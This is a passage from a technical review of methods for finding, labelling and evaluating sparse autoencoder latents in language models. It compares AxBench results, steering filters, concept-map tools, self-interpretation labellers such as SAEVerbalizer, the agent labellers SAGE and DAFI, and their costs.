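Difference in means subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones and uses the result as the concept's direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a direction for detection and steering together. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning. The word-count baseline is a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs.

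The labelled latents did better than chance but much worse than counting words. The ranking of methods changed little when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. Real searches are harder than this test, because Wu and colleagues knew which latent had each label, while a researcher also has to find the label, which may be worded differently from the search.

When Wu and colleagues instead measured every latent on the training examples and picked the best detector for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap to difference in means. The dictionaries often had a latent that could detect the concept well, but it wasn't the one with the matching label. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the labels, which they think focus too much on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

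The gain may overstate what better labels could achieve, though. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a latent could score well by responding to differences in style between the two models. Word counts did almost as well as the selected latents, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in the generated text.

Choosing latents by detection didn't help steering. The average fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This fits the earlier evidence that latents which detect a concept often have little effect on the output.

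AxBench also shows that doing without a catalogue is cheap, since training a ReFT-r1 direction cost about $0.008 per concept. Wu and colleagues trained a model on about 16,000 concepts to turn a written description directly into a direction. On concepts it had not seen, its directions at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.945 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.965 for 9B, close to directions trained on examples. The generated directions were weaker at steering, scoring 0.415 and 0.466 compared with 0.509 and 0.630 for those trained on examples. For someone who only needs a detector for a known concept, this works better than searching by label.

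### Choosing latents for steering

Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. They repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only latents with a high output score, their measure of whether boosting a latent makes the tokens it promotes more likely.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeat without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
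| Repeat with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered latents beat difference in means and approached LoRA, which scored 0.602 and 0.580 at these layers. Prompting scored much higher, at about 1.07. But three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 came from repeating the experiment, before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge model may explain why the repeat scored higher.

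Filtering also drops the concepts whose latents steer badly, while the other methods' averages include every concept. In a separate experiment, even a much looser cut-off of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. A researcher can use the filter to spot a latent that won't steer well, but not to find a replacement.

A later test on Gemma 2 2B was less favourable to the output score. *From Input to Output* compared ways of ranking 500 AxBench latents at layer 20, averaging the steering score over different shares of latents kept. Ranking by a language model that read descriptions of each latent's input and output did 30.5% better than ranking by the output score and 23.2% better than using no filter. By these figures, the output score did about 6% worse than no filter.

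Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched latents to the tags that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". The score for each match is a weighted form of F1 that treats an active latent as a prediction of the tag:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts on which the latent is active, FP is the number of untagged posts on which it is active, and FN is the number of tagged posts on which it is inactive. A latent counts as active on a post if it fires on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. The weight w adjusts the score as if every tag occurred on one post in 1,000. For a tag that actually occurs on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so each false positive counts about ten times.

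Jørgensen and Hansen removed rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. A random sample of 100 latents with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as in AxBench.

Better labels and better latents both contributed to the improvement. The latents that the matching process selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. The test shows that some latents in a dictionary of 131,072 are excellent matches for a tag, but not how often a researcher looking for a particular concept would find one.

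Other recent work also uses example texts to choose latents. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which introduces a suite of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes finding latents either by reading automatic labels or by comparing each latent's average activation on texts with and without the target property. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) looks for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope latents that are active across a whole batch of examples, then tests each one's direction.

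Using examples to choose latents doesn't guarantee the best choice either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering. Latents with directions similar to a linear probe's had comparable effects, which suggests adding related latents that splitting has separated. A search that returns only one latent would miss these.

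### Browsing a map of labels

A researcher who doesn't know what to search for can browse instead. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, which places labels with similar meanings near each other on a map. Users start with a small number of representative latents and zoom in to see the others around them. The demonstration covers 36,864 latents from one layer of SmolLM2, with labels written by GPT-5 mini.

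The map makes it easy to spot groups of similar labels. At least five latents have labels about decorative symbols, such as arrows and bullets, that mark menus or lists. But the tool compares labels, not the latents' directions or activations, so these latents could be near-copies or different latents with similar labels. A latent with a wrong label will appear in the wrong part of the map.

Some of the labels look wrong. The labelling prompt marked active tokens with double angle brackets, and several labels describe the brackets as part of the text. Marcílio-Jr and Eler list "placeholder markers" made of such brackets among the concepts they found. These labels probably reflect the prompt's formatting rather than anything the latents respond to. The paper describes a single use case and doesn't report a user test.

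ConceptViz also has a map of labels, but it lets users check a label against the latent's behaviour. For each latent, it ranks sample texts by activation and by similarity to the label. A text that ranks high on activation but low on similarity may reveal something the label leaves out. A search for "plant" led to latent 983 in layer 4, labelled as about plants and related topics. One text that activated it strongly used "plant" to mean a factory, so the latent responds to the word as well as to the botanical concept.

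Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students who had worked on language models. Each spent 20 minutes looking for the latent most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their choice. The students liked using the tool, giving it average ratings of 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 for ease of use, usefulness and similar qualities. These ratings don't show whether its searches work, and Li and colleagues don't report how many students found a suitable latent. The students also didn't try another tool for comparison.

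### Measuring the search itself

Direct measurements of how well label search works seem to be missing from the literature. The usual measures would be:

precision = relevant latents returned / all latents returned

recall = relevant latents returned / all relevant latents in the dictionary

Precision is fairly easy to measure because a researcher only has to test the latents the search returns. Recall is harder because it requires finding the relevant latents the search missed. The F1 score used by Jørgensen and Hansen measures how well one latent matches a tag across posts, so it doesn't measure how many relevant latents a search would miss.

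AxBench's data could provide a first estimate of how often a search finds a good latent for a concept. For each concept, a researcher could use the example texts to find the latents that detect it best, then check whether a search for the concept returns any of them in its first ten results. The queries would need new wording, since AxBench took its concepts from the labels. The texts would also need to come from a single writer, so that a latent couldn't score well by responding to style.

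### Known and unknown concepts

The weak results above mostly come from tasks such as detection and steering, in which the researcher already knows the concept. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper (*Position* (2025)), argues that dictionaries are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. Such a concept might be a property of patients' records that predicts their health.

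Smith and colleagues had one such success while preparing their data on harmful intent. They looked at which latents best separated harmful from harmless requests. One seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless set contained questions. A classifier could have scored well by learning that difference, so they corrected the data. They interpreted only the few latents that differed most between the two sets, and didn't need to search for a concept. A wrong label does less harm in this kind of work because a researcher can read the activating texts for each latent on a short list.

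Discovery may not require a dictionary either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple baselines could also reveal misleading patterns and poor-quality data. One such baseline, according to Smith and colleagues, was to train an ordinary linear probe and read the texts that activated it most strongly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found that adding dictionary-based classifiers to a set of standard ones did not consistently improve detection of known concepts.

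## Labelling from a latent's direction or by experiment

An explainer given only a fixed set of activating texts can miss what a latent responds to, and a search by label will then fail to find that latent. Two newer approaches add other evidence. In one, a language model receives the latent's direction and describes it. In the other, an agent writes new texts, checks whether they activate the latent, and revises the label.

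### Models that describe their own latents

A latent's decoder direction has the same number of dimensions as a language model's token vectors, so it can take a token's place in a prompt. Kharlapenko and colleagues used this in 2024 to have models explain their own latents. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work. The researcher asks the model what a placeholder means and replaces the placeholder's vector with the latent's direction multiplied by a number α. The model then writes an explanation.

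The right α differs between latents, and for each one it usually lies in a narrow range. Outside that range, the model's explanations are just as fluent but unrelated to the latent. For one latent in a Llama dictionary from the company Goodfire, the model wrote about a small hill when α was 1 and about a formal meeting when α was 3.

Pepper and colleagues keep the language model frozen and train only a small adapter:

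f(h) = αh + b

Here h is the latent's direction, and b is a single vector learned from thousands of labelled latents. For Llama-3.1-8B the adapter has 4,097 parameters, and b accounts for about 85% of the improvement in predicting the training labels. With b alone, the model writes a generic label, so b seems to supply the form of a label and h the content. With a larger version of the adapter, the model labelled the Goodfire latent as code that defines event handlers, and at least 98% of the texts written from those labels activated the latent.

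### How SAEVerbalizer is trained

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, retrain much of the language model itself. They use Gemma 3 models and Gemma Scope 2's residual-stream dictionaries of 262,144 latents. A fixed prompt ends with "The target concept is:". At the layer the dictionary belongs to, the method adds the latent's direction v to the prompt's last four tokens:

h′ = h + 0.2 × n × v / ‖v‖

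Here h is a token's activation vector and n is the average length of the four vectors. Training keeps the layers up to this point frozen, so that v keeps its meaning, and adjusts the later layers until the model completes the prompt with the latent's label. The prompt contains no text that activates the latent.

The training labels came from Neuronpedia, and Meng and colleagues found that most were unusable. They checked 200 random latents from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B by hand. For 155 of them, the strongest activating texts had no coherent pattern, and only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate label. So 11.5% had both a pattern and an accurate label, while *DECODE* reported that roughly 50% of labels were sound for a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. This doesn't show that the newer suite is worse, because the dictionaries differ in width and training, and the judges may have differed in strictness. But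 it would be unwise to assume that half the labels in Gemma Scope 2's wide dictionaries are sound.

Meng and colleagues had Qwen3-30B filter the labels. A label passed if the latent's strongest examples shared a clear pattern and the label was specific and fitted at least 87.5% of them. The sizes of the training and test sets imply that at least 19% of the dictionary's latents had labels that passed at layer 16, but only 5 to 10% at layer 31. Latents without a Neuronpedia label count as failures in these percentages.

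### Results on unseen latents, dictionaries and models

To score a new label, the same Qwen model compares it with Neuronpedia's label for that latent. It answers yes if the two mean the same, overlap strongly or are directly associated, or if one includes the other. These are the shares of yes answers on 1,000 unseen latents that met the training standard:

| Model and layer | Training labels | Agreement |
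|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | None | 1.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 1,500 | 36.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 48,000 | 52.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 53 | 24,000 | 26.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 24,000 | 37.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 24,000 | 17.6% |

Models learn most of the skill from a small number of labels, and larger models do better. Scores tend to fall in later layers, perhaps because fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words, though differences between the dictionaries may also contribute.

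All of these test latents had passed the filter, so even the 52.3% figure applies only to the latents that are easiest to label. The trained model would also write a label for a latent with no pattern, and a reader could not tell from the label that it was worthless.

The model trained on layer 16 also works for another dictionary at that layer without further training. On a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with 65,536 latents, agreement was 64.4%, higher than on the dictionary used for training. Both dictionaries decompose the same activations, so a given direction has the same meaning in each.

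Using it for a different language model takes one more step. Meng and colleagues run the same web text through both models and fit a matrix W and a constant vector c that turn one model's activation x into the other's, approximately Wx + c. To convert a direction v, they need only W, because the constant cancels:

[W(x + v) + c] − [Wx + c] = Wv

With this conversion, the 27B model labelled latents from the 1B model about as well as the 1B model's own labeller did (18.2% agreement against 17.6%). It did worse than the 4B model's own labeller on latents from the 4B model (32.8% against 37.6%). All three models are from the Gemma 3 family and use the same tokenizer, so these results provide little evidence of how well a Gemma labeller would work for Llama Scope.

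### Whether a trained labeller can beat its training labels

Agreement with Neuronpedia can't show that a new label is better than the old one. For instance, latent 14949 fires most strongly on "forever" in every example. Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and SAEVerbalizer labels it "forever". If the judge had called these labels different, SAEVerbalizer's would have counted as a failure even though it is the better one.

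Pepper and colleagues used two tests on which a labeller can score higher than the labels it was trained on. In the first, a model writes texts from a label, and the score is the share of those texts that activate the latent at all. The second is detection, scored here by F1. The results below use the simple adapter described above and cover Llama Scope on Llama-3.1-8B and Goodfire's dictionary on Llama-3.3-70B.

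| Labels | Llama Scope: texts that activate | Llama Scope: detection F1 | Llama 70B: texts that activate | Llama 70B: detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing label | 36.6% | 0.722 | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| Existing label and five paraphrases | 41.1% | 0.712 | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Trained adapter | 46.1% | 0.706 | 66.8% | 0.760 |

Each method had six candidate labels per latent. Repeating the same label six times gives no benefit from the extra candidates, so the paraphrases are the fairer comparison. The adapter beats the paraphrases on both tests for the 70B model. On Llama Scope, it wins only on new texts, and a version with more parameters ties with the existing labels on detection.

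Pepper and colleagues compare this to a regression line, which can be closer to the truth than the noisy points it was fitted to. If one label is wrong by accident, thousands of others can outweigh it, but they don't correct an error that most labels share. If the training labels are usually too broad, a labeller that imitates them will also learn to write overly broad labels.

*SAEExplainer* corrects for this with feedback from the latents. Its model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, then writes several candidate labels for each new latent. Another model writes texts from each candidate. The candidate whose texts activate the latent most strongly becomes the preferred answer, and a plausible but weaker one becomes the rejected answer. The labelling model then trains on these pairs for two rounds. At layer 15 of Llama Scope, the first round raised the score on Gur-Arieh and colleagues'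 input test by 20 points over imitation alone.

In the main comparison, the finished model's labels scored higher on this test than Neuronpedia's default labels at both Llama Scope layers, with 68.0% against 49.0% and 77.7% against 56.0%. Ordinary labels written by GPT-5 scored 63.3% and 77.3%. A trained labeller can therefore do better than the labels it was trained on, but using a stronger explainer gives most of the same improvement. The training also rewards labels for producing texts that activate the latent, which is close to what the input test measures.

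### SAGE

Agents apply the same kind of feedback to one latent at a time, without training a model. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that starts with a latent's ten strongest examples and writes four possible explanations. For each one, GPT-5 writes a test sentence, runs it through the language model and the dictionary, and checks the latent's activation. It then accepts, rejects or rewrites the explanation, or tries another sentence. The final label can combine several accepted explanations, which suits latents with more than one meaning.

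For latent 5125 in layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's label mentions "lock-related constructs" in multithreaded code. SAGE tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" and it didn't activate the latent, so SAGE's label excludes ordinary uses of "lock".

The comparison of SAGE with Neuronpedia covered ten latents at each of four layers, and GPT-5 wrote the labels for both methods from the same examples. A sentence written from a label counted as a success if it activated the latent to at least half of its highest known activation. On Gemma 2 2B, success rates ranged from 56% to 97% for SAGE and from 28% to 75% for Neuronpedia, with SAGE ahead at every layer. The gains in predicting activations token by token were much smaller, between 0.03 and 0.15 in correlation.

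Some of SAGE's labels would be hard to find in a search. One begins "m-final subword detector" and then ranks letter combinations by activation strength. This label is useful to someone studying the latent, but few people would search for anything like it.

### DAFI

*From Input to Output* presents an agent called DAFI that describes the text that activates a latent, the tokens the latent promotes, and the connection between the two. For example, one latent activates on text about tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai", so the connection is from tourism to particular destinations. DAFI scores the three descriptions separately and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds. Across 250 latents from Gemma 2 2B, all three descriptions passed for 8% of latents at first and for 80% after revision.

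DAFI can test a latent without stored activating texts by inserting each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma's vocabulary into a very short prompt and checking which ones activate it. For latent 3450 in layer 18, no token activated it by itself, but 39 did when DAFI put "Despite" in front, including "soundness" and "flawless". For latent 1830 in the same layer, Neuronpedia's examples mostly showed the word "the", while probing found Italian words for "in the", such as "nella".

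Probing saves computation only when few latents need labels. It takes about 0.6 million token positions for a single latent, compared with 4.7 million for the text sample behind Neuronpedia's examples, but one pass over that sample covers every latent in the dictionary. Probing 100 latents took 8.8 million positions, and the resulting descriptions of activating text scored slightly lower than those that started from Neuronpedia's examples (88.5% against 91.4%).

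DAFI also saves successful revisions and turns recurring ones into general instructions for later latents. After it had worked through 120 latents, the pass rate on 50 others had risen from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds had fallen from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the rise came from the first 20 latents. The instructions also helped on dictionaries for a Qwen model, cutting token use by about 15%.

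*From Input to Output* compares DAFI with SAGE on the same 100 Gemma Scope latents:

| | SAGE | DAFI |
|---|---|---|
| Matching texts that activate the latent | 84.6% | 91.6% |
| Near misses that don't activate it | 72.8% | 91.2% |
| Tokens used per latent | 796,000 | 758,000 |

The larger gap is on near misses, which DAFI uses to revise its description of the activating text. DAFI also keeps its best round, so part of its score may come from a lucky set of test sentences. Neither agent's paper compares the agent with EleutherAI's pipeline on detection. On that test, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent scored slightly below the standard labels. So the agents may lead only on tests like the ones they use to revise their labels.

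### Token lists from the weights

Liu and Deng describe latents from the weights alone, by listing the tokens that best match a latent's encoder and decoder directions. For latent 0 in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the list for the decoder direction includes "freezer", "chilled" and "coldest".

A latent counts as meaningful if it passes three tests: its top ten tokens are similar in spelling, their vectors are similar, and a few tokens stand out clearly from the rest. The share that passes depends heavily on the cut-offs, falling from 50% with looser settings to 10% with stricter ones for Gemma 2 9B. Llama-3-70B's judgements mostly matched the classification (a kappa of 0.83), but the comparison included only latents that had passed all three tests or failed all three.

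The lists reflect real effects. Liu and Deng paired latents that passed with similar latents that failed, switched off each one, and measured the change in the score of its top token. The change was larger for the latent that passed in 88 to 100% of pairs.

These lists aren't sentences, so detection scores can't be used to compare them directly with ordinary labels. A catalogue could still index them, so someone who searched for "freezer" would find latent 0 even if an explainer had labelled it badly. The search would still miss latents that depend on longer context.

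### Which method could cover a whole suite

The table below compares the cost of writing labels at $0.34 per million tokens, the rate implied by EleutherAI's scoring prices. The standard pipeline's figure covers only the examples in its prompts. SAEVerbalizer's figure is based on the length of its prompt and its 15-token limit per label.

| Method | Tokens per latent | 100 latents | Llama Scope, 21 million latents |
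|---|---|---|---|
| SAEVerbalizer, after training | About 70 | Under $0.01 | $500 |
| Standard pipeline | 1,280 | $0.04 | $9,100 |
| DAFI | 758,000 | $26 | $5.4 million |
| SAGE | 796,000 | $27 | $5.7 million |

The agents ran on newer models that may cost more per token, though discounts for repeated text would lower their bills.

SAEVerbalizer also has to be trained separately for each layer, and the largest runs for the 27B model took eight GPU-hours (two hours on four GPUs). At that rate, training for Llama Scope's 32 layers would take 256 GPU-hours, or about $500 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. That would bring the cost of labelling the whole suite to about $1,000, a ninth of the standard pipeline's cost. This estimate assumes that the method works for attention and MLP dictionaries, which Meng and colleagues didn't test, and it leaves out the cost of filtering the training labels.

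The saving is small compared with the cost of scoring. Testing all of Llama Scope by detection would cost about $123,000 at EleutherAI's prices, however the labels were written, and would still require texts that activate each latent. Skipping the tests would be risky, because SAEVerbalizer disagrees with the reference label for nearly half of even the well-behaved latents.

For tens of millions of latents, the standard pipeline with a recent explainer is therefore still the safer choice. SAEVerbalizer would be more useful as a check on the standard labels, because it relies on different evidence and costs little to run. If the two labels differ, a researcher would know to examine the latent before relying on either. The agents make sense for the few latents that an experiment depends on. At that scale, $26 per hundred latents is a minor expense, and the record of failed test sentences shows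 where each label stops applying.
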